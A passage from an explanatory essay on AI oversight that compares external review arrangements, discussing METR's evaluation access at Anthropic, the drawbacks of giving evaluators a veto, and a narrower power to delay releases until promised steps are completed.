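| Medical review board | Usually the hospital or the company | The full research plan | Long, but before the emergency | Yes |
| Rivals with an agreement | One another | What they allow each other to check | The same for all | No, unless the agreement has penalties |

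Review boards aren't especially independent, since many belong to the hospital that wants to run the trial. They are still among the strongest defenders of procedure here, because researchers can't legally begin without their approval. METR is more financially independent of Anthropic and sees far more than an outsider would, but Anthropic can read its criticism and proceed anyway. That freedom is partly why a company in a race can accept the arrangement. Reuters notes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down.

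Giving evaluators a veto would have drawbacks. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic could plausibly be read in more than one way, so a cautious evaluator might block a harmless model for months. A company would also try harder to choose a friendly evaluator if an unfriendly one could stop its launch.

A narrower power would avoid some of this. An evaluator could be allowed to delay a release only until the company had completed the steps it promised, such as publishing a report or waiting for an outside review. The evaluator wouldn't have to decide whether the model was dangerous, and the company could end the delay by keeping its promises.
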